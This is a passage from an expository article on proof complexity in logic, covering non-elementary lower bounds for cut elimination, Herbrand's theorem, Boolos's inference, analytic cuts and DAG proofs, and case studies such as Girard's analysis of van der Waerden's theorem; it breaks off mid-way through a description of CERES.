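We can interpret Cₖ by reading its only relation symbol, P(x, y, z), as x + 2ʸ = z and its starting object as 0. The two assumptions are then that every x has a successor, x + 2⁰, and that adding 2ʸ twice is the same as adding 2ʸ⁺¹. The conclusion is that there is a chain of objects, beginning with 2⁰ = 1, in which each object is 2 to the power of the one before. The chain runs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on up to 2ₖ, so proving Cₖ amounts to proving that a very large number exists.

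In *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem*, Statman (1979) also proved a non-elementary lower bound, but on the growth that comes from replacing a proof's quantifiers with particular cases.

### A short proof that reaches 2ₙ

Pudlak gives a version of these results in which the source of the growth is easier to see. We assume that a property I of numbers holds for 0, and that it holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. We also assume a few facts about addition and powers of two, such as 2ˣ⁺¹ = 2ˣ + 2ˣ. The goal is to prove I(2ₙ) without induction for I, which would make the proof trivial.

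Call x a safe jump if adding x to a number with property I always gives another number with property I:

$$K(x):\quad \forall y\,\bigl(I(y) \to I(y + x)\bigr)$$

The sum of two safe jumps is a safe jump, because we can make one jump and then the other. In particular, doubling a safe jump gives a safe jump. Now consider the numbers x for which 2ˣ is a safe jump:

$$J_1(x):\quad \forall y\,\bigl(I(y) \to I(y + 2^x)\bigr)$$

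For a particular number k, J₁(k) is the lemma Lₖ from the P(2ⁿ) example, with I in place of P. That example needed a separate lemma for each k, but here the exponent is a variable and two facts cover every case. J₁(0) is true because 1 is a safe jump, and J₁(x) implies J₁(x + 1) because 2ˣ⁺¹ is twice 2ˣ.

So J₁, like I, holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. If J₁ holds for x, then I holds for the exponentially larger number 2ˣ, because we can jump there from 0.

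The argument used nothing about I beyond its two assumptions, and J₁ satisfies both of them, so we can repeat the construction with J₁ in place of I. Writing J₀ for I, we define

$$J_{i+1}(x):\quad \forall y\,\bigl(J_i(y) \to J_i(y + 2^x)\bigr)$$

and prove the same two facts at each level. For n = 4, J₄(0) and one step give J₄(1), and then each level hands an exponentially larger number down to the level below:

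$$J_4(1) \;\Rightarrow\; J_3(2) \;\Rightarrow\; J_2(4) \;\Rightarrow\; J_1(16) \;\Rightarrow\; I(65{,}536)$$

Reaching 2ₙ takes 3n + 1 short arguments: two for the facts at each of the n levels, one for the step from 0 to 1 at the top, and one for each of the n descents.

| n | Short arguments with lemmas | Times I occurs in Jₙ | Steps from x to x + 1 in any cut-free proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | at least 4 |
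| 3 | 10 | 8 | at least 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 16 | at least 65,536 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | at least a number with 19,729 digits |

As the middle column shows, each J contains the one below it twice, so Jₙ written out in full contains I 2ⁿ times, and the number of symbols in the proof grows exponentially even though the number of arguments does not. Robert Solovay avoided this by replacing Jᵢ(x) with a formula Tᵢ(x, v) that records its truth value, with v = 0 if Jᵢ(x) is true and some other v if it is false. Each T can then be written with only one copy of the T below it, by quantifying over the places where that copy is needed.

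With that refinement, the theorem is that, for some fixed polynomial p, the statement that I(2ₙ) follows from the assumptions has a proof with cuts that has at most p(n) symbols, but every cut-free proof has at least 2ₙ lines.

### Herbrand's theorem and the lower bound

The last column of the table depends on a theorem that Jacques Herbrand published in 1930, which connects proofs about "some x" with lists of particular cases. Carbone and Semmes give a simple form of it. Suppose A(x) has no quantifiers. Then "there exists x with A(x)" is provable exactly when there are finitely many terms t₁, …, tₘ for which propositional logic alone proves

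$$A(t_1) \vee A(t_2) \vee \dots \vee A(t_m)$$

Logicians call this a Herbrand disjunction. Take the statement that there is an x for which P(x) implies P(x + 1), where P is any property. No single case is provable. For example, "P(0) implies P(1)" fails if 0 has P and 1 does not. But two cases together are enough. "P(0) implies P(1), or P(1) implies P(2)" is always true, because if the first half fails then P(1) is false, and a false statement implies anything.

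Cut elimination gives a quick proof of Herbrand's theorem. Suppose A has no quantifiers. By the subformula property, the only quantified formula in a cut-free proof of "there exists x with A(x)" is that statement itself. Each time the proof introduces the statement, it infers it from A(t) for some term t. Deleting these quantifier steps, and the contractions that merged copies of the statement, leaves a proof of "A(t₁) or … or A(tₙ)", where t₁, …, tₙ are the terms used.

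The same reasoning works for assumptions that begin with "for all". Carbone and Semmes illustrate it with a group defined by a set of relations. A proof from these relations that some product of elements equals the identity can use each relation only finitely many times, and a cut-free proof shows every use.

A cut-free proof of I(2ₙ) must therefore contain a finite list of instances of "I(s) implies I(s + 1)" that, together with some arithmetic facts, imply the goal by propositional logic alone. By the same argument as for P(2ⁿ), the list must include the instance for every number below 2ₙ.

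The bound applies to every cut-free proof, however it was found. Storing the proof as a DAG doesn't help, because no two of the instances are identical. Buss showed that the lower bound still holds when the proof may contain any number of cuts on quantifier-free formulas, so lemmas without quantifiers don't help either.

There is a limit to how much even quantified lemmas can shorten a proof. Suppose the language has a symbol for the tower function, so that I(2ₘ) is a short statement even when m = 2¹⁰⁰. Cut elimination turns a proof of size s into a cut-free proof of size at most about 2ₛ. A cut-free proof of I(2ₘ) needs at least 2ₘ lines, so s must be roughly as large as m. Pudlak uses this to describe theories that are harmlessly inconsistent. Adding "2ₘ does not have property I" to the assumptions creates a contradiction, but its proof is too long for anyone to write out. Rohit Parikh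 introduced theories of this kind in 1971.

### Counting alternations

The lemmas Jᵢ are defined using only "for all", but their quantifiers alternate when moved to the front, because Jᵢ₊₁ has a copy of Jᵢ to the left of an arrow. Moving a "for all" out from the left of an arrow turns it into "there exists", since "if every z has B, then C" is equivalent in classical logic to "there is a z such that if z has B, then C". Each new level therefore adds an alternation, so Jᵢ has i alternating blocks of quantifiers, and each block raises the tower by one exponential.

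Older lower bounds used the depth of the cut formulas, which counts connectives as well as quantifiers. By that measure the lemmas Jᵢ are wasteful, since every level adds both a quantifier and an arrow. Orevkov's formulas forced a tower about a quarter as tall as their depth, and Gerhardy's forced one about half as tall. Buss brought the ratio close to one by rewriting Jᵢ as

$$\forall y_0\, \exists y_1\, \forall y_2 \cdots\; R(y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

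Here each yⱼ is a single number that codes a table of values, and the depth of the condition R stays at 5 as i grows.

For each ℓ, Buss's theorem gives a proof whose height is proportional to ℓ and whose cut formulas have depth at most ℓ + 6. Every cut-free proof of the same conclusion has at least 2_{ℓ−1} inferences, not counting bookkeeping. Nearly all of the cut formulas' depth consists of alternating quantifiers, so removing lemmas with *a* quantifier alternations can force the proof's size up to an exponential tower of height *a* minus a constant. The known upper bound is a tower taller by a constant plus log*(ℓ), the number of times one must take the logarithm of ℓ to bring it down to 1. For any ℓ up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, log*(ℓ) is at most 5.

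Together, the upper and lower bounds also restrict which lemmas can produce a short proof of I(2ₙ). Suppose a proof has fewer than 2₅ inferences, as any proof that fits in the physical universe does, and its cut formulas have at most a alternations. By Buss's upper bound, eliminating the cuts gives a proof with fewer than 2_{a+5+c} inferences, where c is a constant. But every cut-free proof has at least 2ₙ inferences, so a must be greater than n − 5 − c. For large n, any proof of I(2ₙ) with a feasible number of steps must therefore use a lemma with almost n alternations.

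### The pigeonhole principle

In propositional logic the growth is at most a single exponential, and the pigeonhole principle shows that it can be that bad. The principle is that if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box gets at least two balls. To express this without quantifiers, logicians use a variable p_{i,j} for each ball i and box j, meaning that ball i is in box j. The assumptions are that each ball is in some box:

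$$p_{i,1} \vee p_{i,2} \vee \dots \vee p_{i,n} \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n+1$$

The conclusion is that p_{i,j} ∧ p_{m,j} holds for some box j and two different balls i and m. There are six variables and six possible collisions with three balls and two boxes, and 110 variables and 550 possible collisions with eleven balls and ten boxes.

Carbone and Semmes report that proofs of the pigeonhole principle can have size polynomial in n if they use cuts, but must be exponentially large without them. The short proofs work by counting, with intermediate formulas that express how many boxes are occupied after the first few balls are placed, a notion absent from the statement of the principle. A cut-free proof can only split into cases according to where each ball goes.

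The gap also appears in proof systems other than Gentzen's. In *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus*, Cook and Reckhow compared the main proof systems in logic textbooks and found that the usual systems with cut, or with an equivalent rule such as modus ponens, can imitate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length. Analytic tableaux, a cut-free system, cannot imitate them within that limit. Pudlak describes a similar division in first-order logic, where natural proof systems fall into two main classes, the unrestricted and the cut-free. He finds this surprising because the undecidability of first-order logic might suggest that there would be many more.

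Some cuts can shorten a proof without anyone having to think of a new statement. *Investigations into the Complexity* describes a propositional system called KE, which permits cuts only on formulas that already occur inside the theorem, so a computer could list the candidates. KE still obeys the subformula principle, yet it is essentially more efficient than cut-free tableaux, which repeat work because of the form of their rules.

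### Boolos's example

The logician George Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, used a gap of this sort to argue about which logical systems deserve to be taken seriously as accounts of reasoning. His inference has four premises:

- Addition is associative.
- d(x) = x + x for every x.
- 1 has a property L.
- If x has L, then so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that L holds of the result of applying d to 1 many times over. With 128 applications, the result is 2¹²⁸.

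The short proof uses safe jumps again. Its first lemma is that if x is a safe jump for L, then so is d(x). Applying this lemma twice proves a second lemma, that if x is a safe jump, then so is d(d(x)). Applying the second lemma twice covers four doublings, and after seven rounds a single lemma covers all 128. Boolos showed that a standard natural deduction system, which allows lemmas, can prove the result in about 3,280 symbols. In the method of trees, a cut-free system that some textbooks teach instead, the smallest proof has more than 10³⁸ symbols. The argument from Herbrand's theorem gives a length of the same order of magnitude, because a cut-free proof needs an instance of "if x has L, then so does x + 1" for every number from 1 to 2¹²⁸ − 1.

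Both systems prove the same first-order statements, but Boolos thought the difference in proof length was a reason to prefer the one with lemmas. In a passage quoted by Heck (2022) in *Explosion and Cut Required*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Boolos held that the most important advantage of natural deduction was that it lets people develop and use lemmas, more than its resemblance to ordinary reasoning. In a system without them, he wrote, "Sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on". Aryal points out that this has little to do with doubts about infinity. The cut-free derivation is finite, so even a mathematician who accepts only finite objects would agree that it exists, but only the derivation with lemmas can be written down and checked.

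Boolos later published a more extreme example, "A Curious Inference", which people sometimes confuse with this one. It replaces doubling with a function f that grows faster than the tower function, and the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has a certain property. By Heck's account, any derivation in a standard first-order natural deduction system has more symbols than a tower of 64 twos, even though such systems allow lemmas. A proof in second-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects, is long but easily written down. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the necessary lemma quantifies over properties, so it cannot be stated in first-order logic. It can be stated in Lean, so removing lemmas from a Lean library could in principle lengthen proofs even more than the first-order theorems suggest.

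### Needing lemmas and needing human lemmas

These theorems show that cut elimination cannot fully clean a library containing a statement like I(2₅). The statement's cut-free proof is too long to write down, and better algorithms or hardware will not change that. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* points out that the lower bounds also matter in practice for automated provers, because these typically search for cut-free proofs.

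All the first-order examples above were constructed to make cut-free proofs long, so they don't establish how often ordinary mathematics runs into this obstacle. Pudlak acknowledged in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. In the exchange that Heck was answering, Harvey Friedman gave his own standard example, which is essentially I(2₈). He estimated that a proof with lemmas would take about ten pages, while a cut-free proof would not fit in the solar system. Friedman called it a "really interesting open issue" to find familiar, important theorems with the same behaviour.

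He also distinguished a stronger and a weaker version of that question. In the stronger, every cut-free proof of the theorem is too large. In the weaker, every known procedure for eliminating cuts makes the usual proof too large, but an unrelated cut-free proof might still be short. Friedman suspected that a different proof of one important theorem he had in mind might avoid the growth altogether. Everyday lemmas may not cause much growth, since Aryal found that most cuts in mathlib are on statements that the proof uses only once.

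Even where the lower bounds apply, they compare proofs that have lemmas with proofs that have none, and do not compare human-chosen lemmas with other lemmas. A machine that invented its own lemma with enough alternating quantifiers could prove I(2ₙ) as briefly as Pudlak does. A theorem of this type probably cannot single out the human lemmas, because logic cannot express whether a human chose a lemma. At most, the theorems establish how complex some of the lemmas must be.

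That leaves real freedom, as the literature itself shows. Carbone and Semmes present another short proof that reaches a tower of twos, also due to Solovay. It starts from a property F, meaning roughly that a number is feasible to construct, and assumes that F survives addition and multiplication. Its lemmas are

$$F_i(x):\quad \forall z\,\bigl(F_{i-1}(z) \to F_{i-1}(z^x)\bigr)$$

where F₀ is F. These lemmas are about raising numbers to powers, whereas the Jᵢ are about adding powers of two. The proof has a number of lines proportional to n, so neither family is indispensable.

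The two families do share an idea: they turn "this step is safe" into a property of the step, then start again with that property. Buss traces the method to Gentzen, who used it in 1943 to prove forms of induction beyond the natural numbers, and says that others have independently rediscovered it at least twice. These rediscoveries are some evidence that the problem itself leads people to these lemmas, in which case a machine without human examples might find them too. The evidence isn't strong, because everyone who rediscovered the method was a mathematician with years of training in the same tradition.

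The theorems also do not show how hard the lemmas are to find. A ten-page proof can still take a search of unlimited length, since no algorithm can bound the length of a proof from the length of the theorem. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) provides some evidence from tests of higher-order automated provers on variants of "A Curious Inference". Cut-free search had excluded the short proofs from the space the provers explored. When the experimenters added one well-chosen definition as an axiom, the prover E found a 47-inference proof in 0.3 seconds. With that kind of help, provers could generate further key lemmas themselves, so most of the human lemmas in the original proof were replaceable. A person still had to supply the definition, because the provers of the time had no adequate way to search for one.

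## Theoretical ways to keep expanded proofs small

The lower bounds apply to cut-free proofs in Gentzen's system or a similar one. Someone who wanted a library without human-chosen lemmas could try to avoid these bounds by storing proofs more compactly, allowing a few harmless cuts, changing the rules of inference, or removing only the definitions. Each method saves some space, but they differ in how many of the original author's choices they keep.

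### Storing each subproof once

A DAG can merge identical copies of a subproof, as in the doubling example. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) describes a similar proof, which derives a statement Y once, branches in two at each of d levels, and uses Y at the end of every branch. Cut elimination makes 2ᵈ copies of the derivation of Y, but a DAG stores only one.

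The shared node is still the lemma without its name. Here is a small example in Lean:

```lean
theorem both (P Q R S T : Prop) (p : P) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R)
    (s : R → S) (t : R → T) : S ∧ T :=
  have r : R := g (f p)
  And.intro (s r) (t r)
```

Eliminating the `have` gives `And.intro (s (g (f p))) (t (g (f p)))`, in which `g (f p)` occurs twice. As a DAG, the proof looks like this:

| Node | Statement | Obtained from | Used by |
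|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | assumption `p` | 2 |
| 2 | Q | `f` and node 1 | 3 |
| 3 | R | `g` and node 2 | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | S | `s` and node 3 | 6 |
| 5 | T | `t` and node 3 | 6 |
| 6 | S ∧ T | nodes 4 and 5 | |

A program that looks for nodes used by more than one later step will find node 3, and with it the author's lemma, its proof and both of its uses. Only the name `r` is missing. If the author had also stated Q as a lemma, the DAG would not show this, because only one later step uses Q.

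If a proof is only inlined before it is stored as a DAG, a shared node can contain any statement the author invented. After cut elimination, a shared node can contain only parts of the theorem and its assumptions, or instances of those parts. R can still appear because it occurs in the assumption `g`. The DAG of a cut-free proof therefore does not reveal an invented notion such as "safe jump", but it does show which of the available statements are used repeatedly in the proof.

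Sharing cannot do the same for a general lemma applied at different instances, because cut elimination then produces pieces of proof with the same shape but no step in common, as in the proof of P(2ⁿ).

A DAG could share proofs that have the same shape, as Finger's *DAG Sequent Proofs with a Substitution Rule* does for propositional logic. The paper's substitution rule replaces the basic statements in a proven sequent with any formulas, and one node can supply several different replacements. Such a node consists of a general statement, one proof of it and pointers to its instances, so it is a library lemma. Removing the rule requires a separate copy of the subproof for each replacement, and a series of such copies can make the proof grow exponentially.

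Even in propositional logic, sharing identical subproofs does not make up for the loss of cuts. D'Agostino (1990), in *Investigations into the Complexity of Some Propositional Calculi*, reports Alasdair Urquhart's theorem that a family of formulas built with "if and only if" has polynomial-size proofs with cuts, but that their cut-free proofs are exponentially large even as DAGs. The copies that cut elimination makes are identical only at first. As Carbone and Semmes note, a proof may use two occurrences of a lemma in completely different ways, and later steps of the procedure then rewrite each copy according to how it is used. Finger sketches an argument that replacing copies with pointers would keep the growth linear, but Urquhart's theorem rules this out in general.

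Removing the simplest cuts enlarges a proof less. *Cut-free LK quasi-polynomially simulates resolution* shows how to eliminate cuts on atomic statements (those with no connectives) from resolution-like proofs. If the result is a DAG, its size is at most quasi-polynomial, which can grow faster than any fixed power of the original size n but far slower than an exponential. For n = 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial function, n raised to the power log₂ n, is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

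### Allowing cuts on parts of the theorem

The propositional system KE, proposed by Marco Mondadori, permits cuts only on formulas that occur in the theorem. Logicians call these analytic cuts, and nobody can use them to introduce an invented lemma. D'Agostino's analysis shows how much smaller they can make proofs.

KE is a modification of the tableau method, which proves a theorem by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction in every possible case. Consider four statements that cannot all be true:

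$$A \vee B, \qquad A \vee \neg B, \qquad \neg A \vee C, \qquad \neg A \vee \neg C$$

A tableau splits A ∨ B into a branch for A and a branch for B. In the first branch, the last two statements lead to a contradiction between C and ¬C. In the second, splitting A ∨ ¬B creates another branch for A, where the tableau has to repeat the argument about C. This repetition is unnecessary, because A already led to a contradiction in the first branch.

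KE has only one branching rule, which splits a proof into a case where a chosen formula is true and a case where it is false. Here the chosen formula is A. If A is true, the last two statements give C and ¬C. If A is false, the first two give B and ¬B. The argument against A appears once, and ¬A can be used in the other branch, so the split acts as a cut.

These four statements belong to a family that Cook and Reckhow described. The member Hₘ has 2ᵐ disjunctions and 2ᵐ − 1 different letters. D'Agostino gives a KE refutation of Hₘ with 2ᵐ + m·2ᵐ − 2 lines, including the disjunctions.

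| m | Disjunctions | Letters | Lines in KE | Rows in a truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 190 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 11,262 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

One can convert any tableau refutation into a KE refutation at most twice as long, but D'Agostino concludes that the reverse conversion sometimes increases length more than polynomially. That conclusion depends on a lower bound for tableaux on Hₘ that Cook and Reckhow stated without proof, so it is less secure than the KE figures in the table.

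The saving on Hₘ depends on which letters KE splits on. If it always picks the last letter in each disjunction instead of the first, the refutation becomes exponentially large. A program can make a good choice here without mathematical taste. D'Agostino suggests picking a formula that occurs often in the current branch, which the program can find by counting.

For other theorems, no part of the statement is a good enough lemma. D'Agostino cites a theorem by Miklós Ajtai that the pigeonhole principle has no proofs of polynomial size if there is a fixed limit on how often "and" and "or" alternate within a formula. Every part of the pigeonhole principle has very few alternations, so analytic cuts cannot give it a polynomial-size proof. The short proofs use counting formulas that a person or program has to come up with.

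Boolos's example is similar. D'Agostino calls KE an elegant solution to the problem Boolos raised, and KE does show that a system can have useful cuts while using only parts of the theorem. But it does not shorten Boolos's own inference, because "x is a safe jump" is not part of the premises or the conclusion. The only quantified formulas available for analytic cuts are the premises and their instances, which the proof already has, so the proof still needs all 2¹²⁸ − 1 steps.

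Analytic cuts can still make proofs exponentially smaller, and restricting them further can make proofs much larger. Järvisalo, Junttila and Niemelä studied such restrictions in *Unrestricted vs Restricted Cut in a Tableau Method for Boolean Circuits*. They looked at circuit satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of inputs makes a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates output true. A solver can split on the value of any gate. A natural restriction is to split only on inputs, since they determine every other value. In a circuit with K gates and N inputs, this reduces the number of possible assignments from 2ᴷ to 2ᴺ.

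Järvisalo and colleagues built circuits for which this is a bad idea. The top of the circuit makes contradictory demands on two gates, a and b, and each of these is the output of a large subcircuit that encodes the pigeonhole principle. A solver that may split on a finds a contradiction in a few steps whether a is true or false, however large the subcircuits are. A solver that may split only on inputs has to work out that a or b is false, which amounts to proving the pigeonhole principle and takes exponentially many steps. Järvisalo and colleagues considered five restrictions in all, including rules that let the solver work only upwards from the inputs or only downwards from the output, and proved that none of the restricted methods can match free choice of gates to within a polynomial factor. (The comparison leaves out clause learning, in which a solver records new facts as it goes along,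 and which modern solvers use.)

Even a solver that can split on any gate is limited to the gates already in the circuit. When the circuit is just a list of clauses, splitting only on inputs increases proof size by at most a polynomial factor. The valuable cuts are on intermediate gates, which the circuit's designer supplies in practical problems. Similarly, an author who states a theorem using well-chosen intermediate notions makes those notions available for analytic cuts, even after every lemma has been removed.

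A stored proof can also omit propositional reasoning. The proofs in *Expansion Trees with Cut* (2013) record which terms to substitute for the quantified variables, and a checker confirms that the resulting instances prove the theorem by propositional reasoning. Cuts without quantifiers can then be dropped without changing the rest of the proof, but the checker has to find the propositional argument itself. Cuts with quantifiers, which cause the towers of exponentials, still have to be eliminated by transforming the proof.

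### Changing the rules of inference

A cut-free proof might also be shorter in a different proof system. Barrett and Guglielmi (2022), in *A Subatomic Proof System for Decision Trees*, demonstrate this with a family of propositional formulas due to Statman. The first two are

$$S_1 = (\neg a_1 \wedge \neg b_1) \vee a_1 \vee b_1$$

$$S_2 = (\neg a_2 \wedge \neg b_2) \vee \bigl((a_2 \vee b_2) \wedge \neg a_1 \wedge (a_2 \vee b_2) \wedge \neg b_1\bigr) \vee a_1 \vee b_1$$

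If a₂ and b₂ are both false, the first part of S₂ is true. Otherwise a₂ ∨ b₂ is true, and deleting it from the middle part leaves S₁. Each Sₙ reduces to the one before it in the same way, so a proof with cuts can handle the cases one after another and has polynomial size. Cut-free proof trees of Sₙ in Gentzen's system are exponentially large.

In the new system, a basic statement a can also join two formulas. The expression "X a Y" means X if a is false and Y if a is true, as in a decision tree. To remove the cuts on a from a proof of some formula F, the procedure makes two simplified copies of the proof, replacing a with "false" in one and "true" in the other. This removes every cut on a from both copies. The procedure then joins the copies into a decision on a and derives F from it with a short cut-free derivation. This technique gives cut-free proofs of Statman's formulas whose size is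 at most proportional to m^2.5, where m is the size of the formula.

Barrett and Guglielmi point out that, for these formulas, Gentzen-style cut-free proofs were already known to achieve the same bound when stored as DAGs, which share repeated subproofs. They present their method as the main contribution. On an arbitrary proof, the number of copies can double for every distinct basic statement that has a cut on it, so 20 such statements could produce about a million copies. Extra cuts on the same statement cause no further doubling. Barrett and Guglielmi do not expect their decision trees to be as powerful as cuts. If a person wrote the original proof, its case distinctions survive as decisions on the same statements.

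Aguilera and Baaz (2016), in *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter*, obtained a much larger saving by allowing steps that are wrong on their own. They give this argument as an illustration:

1. If Kurt Gödel is Austrian, then Kurt Gödel is Austrian.
2. Hence, if Kurt Gödel is Austrian, then everyone is Austrian.
3. Therefore, there is a person such that, if that person is Austrian, then everyone is.

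The second line does not follow from the first, but the conclusion is true. If everyone is Austrian, any person will do, and if not, anyone who isn't Austrian will do. The argument can be repaired because the conclusion no longer mentions Gödel, who was only a placeholder. The new system accepts such steps if, in the proof as a whole, no placeholder appears in the conclusion, none is used for two different generalisations, and the placeholders do not depend on one another in a circle. Everything provable in this way is also provable in ordinary logic.

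Ordinary cut-free proofs can be longer than cut-free proofs in this system by more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. But the theorems used to show this have the lemmas built into them. Aguilera and Baaz start from theorems that have short proofs with cuts and enormous proofs without. For each lemma A in the short proof, they add the trivial assumption "A implies A" to the theorem, so that an ordinary inference can replace the cut. They then move the quantifiers in these assumptions to the front. The relaxed rules still allow a short proof that uses the assumptions after this change, while ordinary cut-free proofs must be far longer.

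This construction moves the human lemmas out of the proof and into the statement, so it does not provide short cut-free proofs of the original theorems. Aguilera and Baaz also show that no procedure like Gentzen's can eliminate cuts within their system, so the construction offers no ready way to convert an existing library. Training a learner on such proofs would also be a problem, because an intermediate line may be false on its own.

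### Removing definitions and keeping the lemmas

A less ambitious plan would keep the lemmas and remove only the definitions. Simple unfolding can still produce very large formulas, as it did with the coding of ordered pairs. If D₁(x) means C(x) ∧ C(x + 1), D₂(x) means D₁(x) ∧ D₁(x + 1), and so on, then D₂₀(x) written out in full contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, copies of C.

A different wording avoids the copies. D₁(x) is equivalent to

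$$\forall z\,\bigl((z = x \vee z = x + 1) \to C(z)\bigr)$$

which mentions C only once. Using the same wording at every level, D₂₀(x) contains one copy of C and 20 quantifiers. This version of the trick works when both copies of C play the same role. If one of them is negated, the formula has to keep track of whether C is true or false, as Solovay's refinement of the tower proof did by using objects to represent truth values.

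Avigad (2001), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, proved that eliminating definitions lengthens a proof by at most a polynomial factor in any classical first-order theory that proves that at least two objects exist. This is a very weak condition, presumably needed so that two different objects can stand for "true" and "false". Avigad (2003), the journal version, adds that a program can carry out the conversion in polynomial time.

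If a theory proves that every positive number x has a square root, a mathematician might write √x for one of its roots. Logicians call this kind of symbol a Skolem function. Avigad showed that Skolem functions can also be removed with at most a polynomial increase in proof size if the theory is strong enough to represent finite functions as objects, as set theory and ordinary arithmetic are.

Removing Skolem functions can lengthen a proof more if its cuts have already been eliminated. Baaz, Hetzl and Weller proved that removing them from a cut-free proof can make it exponentially longer, and that this is the worst case if the functions were introduced in the standard way. If they were introduced in an optimised way, the worst-case growth is non-elementary. Someone who removed a library's lemmas and then its Skolem functions could therefore see the proofs grow enormously a second time. In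 the relaxed system of Aguilera and Baaz, removing Skolem functions from cut-free proofs lengthens them only linearly.

In an ordinary first-order theory with its lemmas intact, definitions can be removed without greatly lengthening the proof, but this removes little of the human contribution because every lemma remains. The compact wording also preserves how the definitions were nested, since each level becomes a recognisable block with its own quantifier. Avigad's theorems also do not apply directly to mathlib, because Lean's logic is not first-order.

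This trick needs quantifiers, so it doesn't work in propositional logic. Cook and Reckhow studied propositional proofs that may introduce a new letter as an abbreviation for a long formula. They conjectured that the pigeonhole principle would show that such abbreviations can save more than a polynomial factor, but Buss then found polynomial-size proofs of the principle without them. Finger describes the general question of whether abbreviations can save that much as open. He also reports that abbreviations are equivalent, up to a polynomial factor, to the substitution rule, which lets a proof reuse one result at different instances. In propositional logic, therefore, a way to remove definitions with at most polynomial growth would also make it possible to do without general lemmas with at most polynomial growth, provided that the proof could still use ordinary cuts.

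## Case studies: well-known proofs with their lemmas removed

Logicians designed the examples behind the lower bounds so that removing their lemmas would make the proofs much longer. Some have also tried removing lemmas from published proofs that were not designed for this purpose. Two well-known attempts start from proofs by Hillel Fürstenberg, one of them with Benjamin Weiss, that use topology, the study of nearness and continuity, to prove statements about whole numbers. Neither theorem mentions topology, so the subformula property guarantees that a cut-free proof won't either, but it doesn't determine what will replace the topological argument.

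### Van der Waerden's theorem

If the integers are coloured with finitely many colours, at least one colour contains arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 8, 11, 14) of every finite length. Bartel van der Waerden proved this in the 1920s with a purely combinatorial argument about blocks of integers. Fürstenberg and Weiss published a very different-looking proof in 1978. Gerhardy's *Proof Mining in Topological Dynamics* (2008) analyses their proof lemma by lemma.

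The topological proof treats each colouring as a point in a space, where two colourings are close if they agree on a long stretch around 0. A map T shifts every colour one place, so that the colour at n arrives at 0 after n shifts. Suppose some colouring z is close enough to its shifts by n, 2n, …, ln to agree with them at 0. Then z has the same colour at 0, n, 2n, …, ln, which form a progression of length l + 1. The proof takes z from the shifts of the original colouring and their limits, so the original colouring contains a matching progression.

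Finding z takes an induction on the number of maps that must all bring a point back close to itself:

1. For one map T, take the points x, Tx, T²x and so on. The space is compact, so among sufficiently many points two must be close. If these are Tⁱx and Tʲx, with i smaller than j, then Tⁱx returns close to itself after j − i more shifts.
2. Given l + 1 maps, combine each of the first l with the inverse of the last. The result for l maps then supplies points x and y and a number n such that every one of the l + 1 maps, applied n times, carries x close to y.
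3. Strengthen this so that the target y can be any point. This step restricts attention to a "minimal" part of the space, one with no smaller closed part that the maps preserve. Its existence depends on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice.
4. Build a chain of points in which the maps carry each point close to every earlier one. By compactness, two points in the chain are close to each other, so the later one returns close to itself.

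Jean-Yves Girard analysed this proof by hand in a 1987 book. Before eliminating any cuts, he rewrote the proof to avoid step 3, which removed its most abstract idea. The argument in step 1 shows that the number of points needed is the same for every starting point x, although step 1 doesn't state this. By keeping track of this bound, Girard could build the chain without minimality. He then specialised the proof to the space of colourings, put it into first-order form, and eliminated the cuts that "prevent the proof from being purely combinatorial".

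The result, according to *Analysis of Clause set Schema Aided by Automated Theorem Proving* (2015), was the proof that van der Waerden himself had found. It also gives essentially the same bounds. If N(q, k) is a number of consecutive integers that guarantees a progression of length k with q colours, a slightly simplified form of van der Waerden's bound is

$$N(q,2) = q+1, \qquad N(q,k+1) = n_q, \qquad \text{where } n_0 = 1,\quad n_{l+1} = 2\,N(q^{n_l},\,k).$$

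For two colours and length 3, this gives n₁ = 6 and n₂ = 130, although 9 integers are enough. For length 4, the bound is larger than a tower of 2²⁶⁰ twos, although 35 integers are enough.

One might suspect that cut elimination caused these poor bounds, since it enlarges proofs and scrambles their structure. Gerhardy tested this by analysing Girard's version with functional interpretation, a technique that extracts numerical bounds while leaving the lemmas in place. The bounds came out the same. Gerhardy concluded that the two proofs are in principle identical and matched up their parts:

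| Van der Waerden's proof | Girard's version of the topological proof |
|---|---|
| Length of the progression | Number of maps |
| Number of colours | Number of small regions needed to cover the space |
| Treat blocks of integers as single items, which shortens the progression but adds colours | Use fewer maps but demand a smaller distance |
| Make blocks long enough to contain progressions of smaller blocks | Make distances small enough that shifting keeps nearby points together |

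Most of the topology therefore expressed the same construction in different terms, and cut elimination converted it back to the original ones. Better bounds required new ideas. Saharon Shelah found a different combinatorial proof with far smaller bounds, and Timothy Gowers later reduced them to five nested exponentials.

### How CERES differs from Gentzen's procedure

Girard knew which proof he hoped to reach. Alexander Leitsch remarks in *On proof mining by cut-elimination* that people need a goal like this to carry out such a complex transformation by hand. He and Matthias Baaz developed CERES ("cut elimination by resolution") in the hope of automating the work.

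Gentzen's procedure rewrites a proof one cut at a time. CERES begins by examining the whole proof, and separates the inferences that build cut formulas from those that build the final statement. Leitsch illustrates this with a proof that something has property Q. The assumptions are P(a) ∨ Q(b) and "nothing has P", and the lemma is "there is a y with P(y) ∨ Q(y)". From the parts of the proof that contribute to the lemma, CERES collects three clauses:

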